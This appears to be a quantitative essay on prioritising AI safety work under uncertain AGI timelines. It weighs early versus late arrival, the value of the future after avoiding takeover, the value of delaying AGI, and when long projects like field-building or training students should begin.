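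Both arguments are approximations to the slope, Q(1 − Q). When success is unlikely, 1 − Q is close to 1 and the slope is roughly Q, so effort should go where success is most likely. When success is likely, Q is close to 1 and the slope is roughly 1 − Q, so effort should go where failure is most likely. Neither approximation works for intermediate values of Q. If the chance of success is 20% under early arrival and 80% under late arrival, the first approximation makes late arrival look four times as promising, and the second makes early arrival look four times as promising. The slope is 0.16 in both cases, so extra effort does the same good.

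Ladish himself warns against staking everything on one unlikely clever scheme, and says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Commenters on his post argued that a card player can often work out all her outs, but in real life nobody can, and playing to the known outs may ruin others that haven't been noticed. One commenter added that if an out is that the next few turns will go better than expected, playing for ordinary expected value beats almost any version of playing to one's outs. If AGI arrives early, that out is the chance that AGI safety is easier than the pessimists believe, and the researcher's 10% is an attempt to give it a fair weight.

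### Yudkowsky's warning

Ladish was answering Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky thought humanity was so far down the success curve that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". To keep people motivated, he suggested trying to raise the logarithm of the odds of survival, which he called dying with more dignity. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, Ladish had heard Yudkowsky express nearly all of its views on other days.

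If a researcher's aim is for AGI to go well, it would be a mistake for her to maximise the log-odds of success instead of its probability. The success curve is a straight line on a log-odds scale, so doubling the odds counts the same whether success starts at 1% or at 20%. Under the assumptions of the first example, late arrival then loses all its advantage, and she would work on the likelier case. To see why this is a mistake, suppose one plan leaves success at 6% for certain and another leaves it at 1% or 20%, each with a 50% chance. The second plan gives success a 10.5% chance overall, but its average log-odds correspond to only 4.8%, so a person who maximised log-odds would choose the first. Log-odds are more useful for judging small improvements that look worthless alone but could matter if other people's work later brings success within reach.

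Yudkowsky also warned against making convenient assumptions to escape a bleak outlook. In a passage that Ladish quotes approvingly, he says that dying with dignity means "going on mentally living in the world you think is reality". A person who sees no hope may assume that some obstacle will disappear because her work would otherwise be pointless, and then do the same when she meets the next obstacle. One commenter on Ladish's post recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person could get away with about one such assumption.

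The basic long-timelines bet does not make this mistake, because the researcher still gives the 70% chance of early arrival its full weight in her calculation. She would make the mistake if she then planned the rest of her work as though AGI were coming late, or stopped checking whether there was now anything useful to do in case it came early.

The warning also applies when the project depends on further assumptions she has left out. Suppose its 3-point benefit requires governments to cooperate, the new field to attract good people and AI companies to adopt its results. If each has a 50% chance given that the ones before it hold, the expected benefit under late arrival is 0.375 points, and the bet is worth about 0.11 points, compared with 0.7 for the emergency project. Each assumption may sound reasonable on its own, but the chance that all three hold and AGI arrives late is below 4%.

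Believing that early success is hopeless is convenient for someone who would rather do slow academic work than take part in an emergency. It can also make reckless plans look less harmful than they are. If the chance of early success is 1%, a plan that halves the odds lowers that chance by only half a percentage point, so almost any possible benefit seems worth the risk. Allowing for the 10% chance that the true figure is 50%, the expected loss is about 2.1 points, more than four times as much.

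Human intelligence amplification is a current example. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, an essay from August 2026, defends speeding up the genetic engineering of human embryos, sperm or eggs, in the hope that much more intelligent people could reduce the risk from AGI. The usual objection is that AGI will probably come within a decade or two. The essay replies that nobody should be so confident of this, and that the work has a large benefit even if AGI probably will come soon. *New cause area* makes a related case for people whose median estimate for AGI is less than 15 years away. It argues that the main hope on short timelines is a pause or slowdown, but that humanity would still need a way out in the long run, and having one in 40 years instead of 50 would be quite valuable.

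Neither argument assumes that AGI will come late, so Yudkowsky's warning does not rule them out. But a solution that takes 40 years needs AGI to arrive much later than the researcher's project does, or a pause that lasts for decades, and the calculation has to include the probability of that. Even Kokotajlo's earlier forecast left at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, and at 10% a bet needs a leverage ratio of 9. If the success chances were again 1% and 20%, the original advantage of 16 would be enough, but allowing a 10% chance that early arrival is not hopeless would reduce it to 4.7, which is too low.

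## How influence and stakes differ between early and late AGI

The comparison so far has assumed that the same effort produces the same preparedness whether AGI arrives early or late, and that success is equally valuable in both cases. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question both assumptions in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They compare three worlds, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and which differ in much more than the date. Full automation of AI research is a narrower milestone than AGI and would probably come first.

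If AGI comes by 2027, one of today's leading American companies would probably build it, in a world much like the present one. Few governments or industries outside software would use AI heavily, and no binding international agreement would govern it. Takeoff, the period in which automated research makes AI rapidly more capable, would probably be fast because better software alone could drive most of it. People working on AI safety would have plenty of money, much of it from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

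If AGI took until 2035, China would have a substantial chance of leading, especially if it could make its own advanced chips, and other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's American leaders. Governments and firms would have had almost a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. If AGI took until 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. The people who now work on AI safety would understand the problem much better, but they might struggle to find good uses for their money if the field had become crowded or AI development had moved to China.

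For the imagined researcher, whose project will be ready at the end of 2036, only the 2045 world clearly counts as late.

### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

Let *Q* be the chance that AI does not take over, and *V* the value of the future if it doesn't, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is then *Q* × *V*. Someone who raises *Q* by Δ*Q* and *V* by Δ*V* adds

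(*Q* + Δ*Q*)(*V* + Δ*V*) − *QV* = Δ*Q*·*V* + *Q*·Δ*V* + Δ*Q*·Δ*V*.

Taylor and MacAskill call the first term takeover impact and the second trajectory impact. The third is usually small and appears only when the same work has both kinds of impact. Each kind of impact is a product of two factors because its value depends on how well the other problem is handled. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then controls the world's resources, and laws that make a coup harder achieve nothing if AI takes over.

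Most arguments about leverage compare only Δ*Q*, the amount by which people could reduce the risk of takeover. But if a researcher could reduce that risk by 1 percentage point in either 2027 or 2035, she should prefer the year when avoiding takeover would lead to a better future.

### What a future without takeover is worth

To estimate *V*, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires four things. First, no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all resources. Second, no other catastrophe, such as a war between great powers or an engineered pandemic, derails civilisation. Third, enough of the people in power have values that would lead somewhere good after careful reflection. Fourth, people actually reflect well and find ways to combine their different aims. *V* is the product of the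 probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the earlier steps going right.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
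| Good reflection and combination of aims | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| *V* (product) | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The last row differs slightly from the figures in the Forethought note. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the printed result is 0.14. The advantages of 2035 over 2027, 29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill, come from the printed results, which also put 2035 above 2045 by 93% and 58%. Multiplying the factors without rounding puts 2035 above 2027 by 31% for Taylor and 56% for MacAskill, and above 2045 by 75% and 62%. The order of the three dates stays the same, but Taylor's case against 2045 is weaker.

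In the first row, the middle date does best because Taylor considers the risks of an American coup and Chinese dominance both moderate in 2035. She gives the United States an 85%, 55% or 35% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all rivals if AGI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045, and thinks a small group would then seize power with a probability of 22%, 10% or 7%. She gives China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive lead, and puts the risk of extreme concentration at about half if that happens. The total risk for 2027 is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%, mostly from an American coup. The same calculation gives about 20% for 2035 and about 27% for 2045, when nearly all the risk comes from Chinese dominance. (The table implies 25% for 2045, so she must have rounded.)

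Most of the difference between the dates comes from the third and fourth rows, where the estimates have the least support. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the fourth row. If Taylor had used her 2035 estimate of 55% in the fourth row for 2045 as well, *V* would be 0.216 in 2045, slightly above her value for 2027.

Taylor and MacAskill treat these results as tentative. They initially thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines, because short ones seem so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely China is to lead later on. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first. Their main point is that *V* belongs in the calculation.

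Still, the researcher can use these numbers to test her bet, in which the ten-year project gains 3 points and the emergency project 1. With Taylor's values of *V* for 2045 and 2027, the ten-year project is worth 0.3 × 3 × 0.157 = 0.141 and the emergency project 0.7 × 1 × 0.210 = 0.147, so the emergency project is slightly better. With MacAskill's values, the ten-year project is better, by 0.038 to 0.030. A project with a leverage ratio of 3 is therefore too close to call once the value of success can vary, but one with a ratio of 10 would be the better bet on either set of estimates.

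Taylor and MacAskill also differ almost fivefold on the level of *V*, which affects what kind of work to choose. If AI has an 80% chance of not taking over in the 2027 world, raising *V* by a point is worth 0.8 points, while raising *Q* by a point is worth 0.21 points on Taylor's estimates and only 0.044 on MacAskill's. On MacAskill's estimates, someone should work on preventing takeover only if a point of *Q* is at least 18 times easier to gain than a point of *V*, compared with about 4 times on Taylor's.

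### Advice for researchers, funders and others

Forethought's division of labour between researchers and funders follows from these products. Since *V* is 30–50% higher in the 2035 world, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 point in that world should focus on 2027 only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced people may meet this condition, because skill would be the scarcest resource in 2027. They doubt that funders meet it, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully before new organisations and researchers are ready. Longer timelines give funders time to develop both. A slower takeoff would also give funders longer to pay for AI systems that do research, which need no recruiting or training and can be added in any number at the same level of skill.

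Neither date suits the researcher's project, but Taylor and MacAskill's advice for people who want to improve *V* does point to 2045. They expect *Q*, the chance of avoiding takeover, to be higher then, so an improvement in *V* is more likely to matter. This advantage is limited because *Q* cannot exceed 1. If *Q* is 70% under early arrival, even certain survival under late arrival would make the same improvement only 1.43 times as valuable. The researcher needs a ratio of 2.33, which the difference in *Q* could provide by itself only if *Q* were below 43% under early arrival. Otherwise she must also be able to improve *V* by more under late arrival. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people could. People would understand more and have more resources by then, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

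### The arguments for early leverage

In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked for help listing such considerations in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), because his timelines were getting shorter and he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He suggested that AI safety may be more neglected if AGI comes soon, so that each person's work counts for more. Commenters mentioned the catastrophes that could intervene during a long wait, the growth of money and knowledge, and the contacts that safety researchers already had inside the leading AI projects. Nearly all of these considerations reappear in the 2026 debate, where the main addition is *V*.

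Ryan Greenblatt made a fuller case for early leverage in a reply to Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines. Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay but thinks that most people, or at least most of the quality-weighted labour supply, should focus on short timelines. This is partly because he gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful on longer ones. But he would lean the same way on leverage alone, because he thinks short timelines are more neglected, more dangerous, easier to plan for and easier to think about concretely.

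**Neglectedness.** The usual reply is that resources grow. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which produces much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. At that rate, resources would reach 2 to 6 times their 2027 level by 2035, and about 6 to 55 times that level by 2045.

Growth in a person's influence answers the objection only for some people, though. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, a person's leverage depends on their share of the total effort. A student whose influence grows fivefold in ten years gains leverage if total effort doubles over that time, but loses half of it if total effort grows tenfold. The total also includes governments and other latecomers, whose spending could rise much faster than the existing community's. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are still at an early stage of their careers, when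 influence grows quickly, so they are the most likely to gain. An established researcher whose influence has stopped growing loses leverage as total effort grows.

One of the 2020 replies suggested that neglect might not fall steadily with time. After a long AI winter, a period of disappointment and low funding, most people might have stopped thinking about AI safety and might see those who warned about it as discredited. The field would then be neglected if AGI arrived soon or very late, but crowded if it arrived in between. That would favour a project that can survive a decade or more of public indifference.

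If AGI comes soon, people can guess which companies will build it, roughly how the systems will work and who will be in government. Greenblatt adds that it is easier to think practically and about specific things (in "near mode"), which he expects to help people avoid various biases. Taylor and MacAskill reply that a later takeoff would give the world 8 to 18 more years of progress in science and philosophy, perhaps with help from AI, and that their own field is young. People have analysed some important dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years.

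Both sides can be right because they are comparing different things. People working shortly before AGI will know what it will look like, whether that is in 2027 or 2044. In 2044, that knowledge will help those who are still free to choose what to work on. The researcher, however, has to decide in 2026 what a project should deliver ten years later, using today's understanding of a world that will have changed by then. The growth of knowledge therefore supports keeping resources flexible, but it is a poor reason for her to commit now to a detailed plan for late arrival.

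Greenblatt thinks short timelines are riskier and that most interventions do more good in riskier worlds, though he says this depends on how large he thinks the risk is. On the success curve, greater risk makes interventions more valuable only while AGI remains more likely than not to go well. His argument therefore holds for people with moderate fears, but for the most pessimistic it supports betting on long timelines.

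Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons why takeoff would probably be slower on longer timelines. First, improvements in software feed back into AI progress faster than improvements in chip design or production, and AI will probably automate the software loop first. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI arrives later and progress after it is slower. A slower takeoff should make safety work more productive, but the extra warning should also lead governments to do more of that work unprompted. On balance, Taylor and MacAskill expect that takeover risk can be reduced more on shorter timelines.

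People in AI safety may also have more influence if AGI arrives early, because many of them work at or with the leading companies. Later AGI could instead come from a government project, a newer company or a Chinese one, to which they would probably have less access. Delaney argues that political work, by contrast, may be more promising if AGI arrives under a later US administration, because the current one may be unusually unwilling to listen to advocates of AI regulation.

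Delaney finds the arguments for shorter timelines a bit stronger overall, and suggests focusing on the date by which one gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving. For the researcher, who gives 70% to the next ten years, that date is well before 2036. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go into making the future better rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain. Early arrival seems to offer more leverage to people who can do useful safety work immediately, and the case for betting on long timelines is strongest for people who are still gaining influence or who work on making the future better.

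### Delaying AGI instead

If AGI would go better later, the researcher could also try to make it arrive later. Cook and Corlouer's model rules this out by assuming that spending cannot change the arrival date. Without that assumption, the expected value of the future is

*p*(early)·*Q*(early)·*V*(early) + *p*(late)·*Q*(late)·*V*(late),

and moving a small probability *e* from early to late arrival adds

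*e*·[*Q*(late)·*V*(late) − *Q*(early)·*V*(early)].

The value of safety work depends on the slope of the success curve, while the value of delaying AGI depends on how much higher the chance of success is under late arrival than under early arrival. If the chance is 20% under early arrival and 80% under late arrival, the slopes at those two points are equal. But if success is worth the same at both dates, each percentage point of probability shifted from early to late arrival raises the overall chance of success by 0.6 percentage points.

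With the pessimistic figures of 1% and 20%, each point of probability moved from early to late arrival adds only 0.19 points. The researcher's ten-year project was worth 0.9 points, so an attempt at delay would have to move 4.7 points of probability to match it. With the figures of 20% and 80%, it would have to move 1.5 points.

Delay must also still have value after accounting for *V*. The table combines Taylor's and MacAskill's values with illustrative chances of avoiding takeover, which are not theirs.

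| Arrival | *Q* (assumed) | *Q*·*V*, Taylor | *Q*·*V*, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 70% | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 2035 | 80% | 0.220 | 0.054 |
| 2045 | 85% | 0.133 | 0.036 |

Moving AGI from 2027 to 2035 is clearly good on both sets of estimates. Moving it to 2045 is slightly good on MacAskill's and slightly bad on Taylor's, even though takeover becomes half as likely. Delay helps only if *Q*(late)/*Q*(early) is greater than *V*(early)/*V*(late). The right side is 1.34 on Taylor's numbers for a move from 2027 to 2045, so anyone who already gives early success more than about a 75% chance would expect that delay to make things worse. The researcher, who thinks late success is 20 times as likely as early success, would expect it to help on any plausible estimate of *V*.

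These calculations treat a deliberate delay as equivalent to a naturally late arrival, but the two may lead to different worlds. AGI that comes late because it is hard to build will probably also have a slow takeoff. If people hold AI back while chips keep improving, takeoff could be fast once they stop. A slowdown in the United States alone would also increase China's chance of leading, and that chance is the main reason the 2045 values are so low. A slowdown that bound both countries might not increase it.

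The researcher's hours are limited, so she has to choose between the two kinds of work, but success at one makes the other more valuable. If other people moved 5 percentage points of probability from early to late arrival, her chance of finishing in time would rise from 30% to 35%, and her project's value would rise from 0.9 to 1.05 points. Someone who bets on late arrival therefore has a reason to hope that slowdown campaigns succeed, even if she does not join them.

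### How much delay looks achievable

The events of 2026 suggest that it is easier to win support for a slowdown than to bring one about. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said that the world lacks those tools today and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. By September, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

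The delays have been short. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no safety incident prompted it. It also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens who have already moved. Smaller research runs continue. Anthropic says it will extend the pause if it is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

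If the chance of success rises evenly from 1% to 20% over ten years, a six-week pause by the whole industry would add about 0.22 percentage points to it if AGI is going to arrive early, or 0.15 points after allowing for the 70% chance of early arrival. A delay would have to last about eight months to be worth as much as the ten-year project. A pause by one company would delay AGI by less, and possibly not at all. If a rival is ahead, the pause doesn't change when the rival reaches AGI. A company that is ahead can delay AGI by no more than its lead, because a rival would eventually overtake it.

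Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a voluntary delay has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and wants Congress to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Over ten successive models, 90-day waits would delay progress by at most about two and a half years, and 14-day waits by less than five months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. He added that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls, which matters because delay raises *Q* only if people use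 the time.

Amodei and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time is needed to reduce the risks of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that these risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed.

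In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. This is the only delay under discussion that would turn early arrival into late arrival for the researcher. If governments adopted it at once and it worked as intended, AGI would arrive at about the time her project was ready. Nothing companies have done so far comes close to delaying AGI that long. Even a small increase in the chance of such an agreement could be worth more than a good safety project, so people with real influence over governments should take this option seriously.

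### The cost of waiting

Delay has harms that the calculation of *V* leaves out, because Taylor and MacAskill measure the value of the long-run future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and well-aligned superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone was below 97%, since (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would then be more than 40.

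If people can wait for safety to improve, they have to weigh a better chance of success against the chance of dying first. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year. The years before AGI matter little compared with the centuries after it, so waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it raises the probability of success by more than 2.5% of its current value. If that probability is 50%, it has to rise by more than 1.25 percentage points a year.

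Even by this standard, the researcher would choose delay. About 78% of the people now alive would survive a ten-year wait and then have a 20% chance of success, for a combined chance of 15.6%, compared with 1% today. For an optimist who expects the chance of success to rise from 80% to 90%, the same wait would lower the combined chance from 80% to about 70%. Someone's view of the danger therefore matters more here than the number of deaths during the wait.

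In most of the cases Bostrom calculates, the best delay is zero or less than ten years. Longer delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. These results depend on the death rate. If medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for safer AI could harm existing people less than waiting ten years does now. The results also depend on whose interests count. Old and seriously ill people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes that very long delays can be best for them if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

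Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to advance quickly in the first weeks or months after AGI-level systems exist, because researchers could then test the systems themselves, and to remain fairly fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop these systems without delay, sometimes sooner than planned, and then delay full deployment by some months or a few years. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Lifland wants the pause to begin now because he doubts that a year or two of research would be enough to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

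Bostrom's pause could considerably raise the chance of success without helping the long-timelines bet. If companies build AGI in 2031 and wait two years to deploy it, the researcher's project will still be three years from completion when they do.

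## Which work for late AGI has to start now

The researcher could do emergency work now and begin her ten-year project in a few years if AGI has still not arrived. Preparations for early arrival are useful only if people make them soon, whereas late arrival leaves time for more work. This objection to starting the project now is harder to answer than a disagreement about forecasts, because someone can accept the researcher's probabilities and her view of leverage and still tell her to wait.

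The earlier comparison of 0.9 expected points for the project with 0.7 for emergency work included the project's whole value, which is correct only if she must start now or never. Suppose the project would add 3 points under late arrival if she starts now, and 2.5 if she first spends some years on emergency work. Starting now then gains her 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 expected points but forgoes the 0.7 from emergency work. Doing the emergency work first and then the project is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.45 points, compared with 0.9 for the project alone. But if the project would be worthless unless she started now, starting now gains the full 0.9, so the bet on late arrival is still better than emergency work.

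She should therefore start the project now only if

p(late) × loss from postponement > p(early) × benefit of emergency work.

At 70/30, with the emergency work worth 1 point, she should start now only if waiting would lose more than 2.33 points. For a project worth 3 points, that is more than 78% of its value. The required share is smaller for projects with more leverage and larger when late arrival is less likely. A dash in the table means that she should not start now even if waiting would destroy the project's entire value.

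| Project's benefit relative to emergency work | Late arrival 30% | Late arrival 20% | Late arrival 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 78% | – | – |
| 5 times | 47% | 80% | – |
| 10 times | 23% | 40% | 90% |
| 30 times | 8% | 13% | 30% |

### A book that may come too late

Ord estimates that a book begun now keeps about 80% of its value, but his calculation leaves out the option of waiting. The five years he allows cover planning the book, finding a publisher, writing, publication and at least another year before it has much effect. Ord had doubts about starting his earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close. He is now glad he wrote it, because many people working on the biggest risks tell him that it inspired them.

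The 80% is the book's value relative to the same book in a world without a deadline. It doesn't account for the option of writing the book later, or for what else the author could do with five years, though Ord does add that work on AI safety is more neglected now. A straight line between Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and his 50% chance by 2038 gives about 33% within eight years. An author who spent three years on urgent work first would keep about 67% of the book's value instead of 80%. Waiting loses roughly a sixth of what the book is worth if she starts today, so she should do the urgent work first unless the book is worth more than six times as much as that work.

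In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord accepts that the risk of AI arriving first may cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but thinks that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives easily makes up for this. That is a good answer to people who reject every slow project, but it doesn't show that the project should start now. A project worth ten times as much as the urgent work is still worth five times as much after a 50% cut. If it would be worth four times as much as the urgent work when started in three years, starting it now instead adds no more value than the urgent work would.

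### How much a wait costs

Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so more people or money can do little to shorten it. Delaney suggests that some international agreements are like this. Delaying such work can sacrifice little of its value. Suppose the researcher's project takes ten years however many people join it. If she starts three years late, it will be ready at the end of 2039, and the delay matters only if AGI arrives in the three years before that. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year after 2036, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, this happens in 14% of the late cases. She loses about 0.43 points, far less than 2.33. With the same yearly chance of AGI, she would have to wait 29 years to lose 78% of the project's value.

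Waiting three years reduces a project's expected value by 14%, however long the project takes. A thirty-year project is much less likely than a ten-year one to be ready in time, but it loses the same share by waiting. If a necessary step takes ten years, early success may well be impossible, but that alone doesn't mean the step must begin this year.

The objection is weaker if the wait has no clear end. The researcher counts AGI as early if it arrives within ten years, so if she waits until she can rule that out, she starts at the end of 2036 and loses 40% of the project's value. Even then, someone may expect AGI within the next few years, and emergency work may look as pressing as before. If she keeps putting the project off for that reason, she loses all of its value. Anyone who plans to do the long-term work later therefore needs to decide in advance what would make them switch, such as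 a date or a slowdown in AI progress.

Waiting does more damage when the work compounds. A community that grows at a steady rate but starts three years late stays three years' growth behind. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's growth at 10–25% a year, and at that rate a three-year delay leaves a community 25–49% smaller. If the community also has to exist for ten years before it is useful, the chance of being too late raises the total loss to 36–56%. That loss justifies starting a project now if it has ten times the leverage of emergency work, but not if it has three times.

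Some movements grow faster. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. Steady growth from two founders to 10,000 members would have been about 65% a year. At that rate, starting three years late would leave a movement 78% smaller at any given time, almost exactly the loss the researcher needs. But a movement usually grows quickly until it has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, and then levels off. If it levels off well before AGI arrives, a late start may make little difference to its size by then.

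### When waiting makes the work better

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) is an early account of why an hour of work can be worth more at one time than at another. His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so a researcher who starts early may spend a decade on the wrong risk, on the wrong part of the right risk, or on something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If so, postponing the research increases its expected value, and the researcher should wait even if she has no emergency work to do.

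Ord gives four reasons for starting earlier. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before it has gone far. People who improve their skills or gain influence early have longer to use them. Early recruitment can help a movement grow, and an hour spent on movement building might yield a hundred extra hours of work later. The last reason is serial depth, the number of stages that must be completed in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord is least certain of this one. His business examples suggest starting at most a couple of years ahead, far short of the researcher's ten.

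Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on growth, self-improvement and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. When he wrote, the median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040 in a survey of 174 experts, and 2050 in the subgroup from the top 100 AI researchers. The decade he had in mind is now over and many forecasts put AGI much closer, so it is time for anyone preparing for early AGI to research specific risks. For late AGI, Ord's reasoning still favours building up people, influence and other resources that can be used on whatever problem proves important.

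He allows some exceptions. Early research can reveal whether a risk is real, make a subject respectable enough to attract other academics, and give a young movement something concrete to offer donors and recruits. In each case, its value comes mainly from its effect on later work.

### Fields, students and other long projects

**Founding a field** is the strongest case for starting now, because early members train and attract later ones. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. If a founder waits, the field has less time to grow and may be too small when governments start asking for help. Waiting does much less harm if someone else founds the field in the meantime.

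Training students is similar but usually compounds more slowly. Forethought considers outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027 than if it happens in 2035 or 2045. Suppose a programme takes one group of students a year, each group needs five years to become useful, and AGI arrives in 2041. Starting in 2027 produces ten useful groups, and starting in 2030 produces seven. The delay reduces the benefit by 30%, or by more if the first groups would have taught the later ones. According to the table, a loss of that size justifies starting now only for someone with an unusually good opportunity or little to contribute to emergency work.

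Political careers depend more on steps taken in order. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, which can lead to more influential ones. Elections fall on fixed dates, so waiting a year to support a candidate may delay their whole career by two or four years.

**A doctorate** can often wait. The student gets the full benefit only once she finishes, but starting later mainly shortens the time she has to use it. If it takes five years and AGI arrives in 2041, starting in 2027 gives her nine years of use and starting in 2030 gives her six, a third less. The case for waiting is clearer for the two-year master's degree that Trevor Levin analysed in *Timelines to what?*. With his leverage-weighted shares, going straight into a policy job scored 87 and taking the degree at once scored about 61. If the student works in 2027 and 2028, takes the degree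 in 2029 and 2030, and then returns to work with his assumed 40% boost, she scores about 88, slightly more than without the degree. This assumes that the importance of 2029–2032 is spread evenly across the four years.

A Chinese AI safety community would take a long time to build, and Forethought expects China's attitude to safety to matter more if AGI comes later. Chinese researchers and officials who take an interest now would need years to reach senior positions, and could recruit others along the way. They could also turn to new problems, so failing to foresee those problems today matters less than it would for a detailed research plan. The case for starting now would be stronger if worsening relations between China and the West were likely to cut off contacts that are possible today. Forethought uses work of this kind to argue that people can't always put off preparations for late AGI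 without losing something.

**Foundational research**, such as work on what it would mean for an artificial agent to reason reliably, can be highly serial. One insight often depends on another, so extra researchers may hardly speed it up. But starting early also risks nearsightedness, since a theory about the wrong kind of AI could be useless. A sensible compromise is for a few people to start now while most wait, because the first steps of a serial project can use only a few people.

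**Human intelligence amplification** is the most serial case, because money cannot make children grow up faster. Suppose a programme needs thirty years before enhanced people can contribute to AI safety. With the researcher's 30% chance of late arrival and a 5% yearly chance of AGI after that, the programme has about an 11% chance of being ready in time. Waiting three years lowers this to about 9%. Starting now would mean giving up 0.7 expected points of emergency work. To justify that, her own contribution to a programme that finished in time would have to raise the chance that AGI goes well by about 46 percentage points, which is not credible for one person. A geneticist whose emergency work would be worth a twentieth as much would need to raise it by about 2.3 points.

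People can also get opportunities that won't recur, such as an offer to lead a new institution. Postponing one of these comes closest to destroying its whole value. Ord told Wiblin that people with rare chances to build institutions or to gain influence over a decade shouldn't abandon them because AI might arrive first. This advice is sound when the chance really is rare, but someone who could get a similar offer in three years has much less reason to follow it.

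Governments can often do both kinds of work at once. In the interview, Ord extends his volcano example to a town whose experts disagree about whether an eruption could come within a year or in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it couldn't build defences within a year. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late. The two tasks call for different skills, so the builders give up little by starting now. People in AI safety who are badly placed to help in an emergency likewise give up little by starting now on work for late AGI.

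### What carries over from early to late

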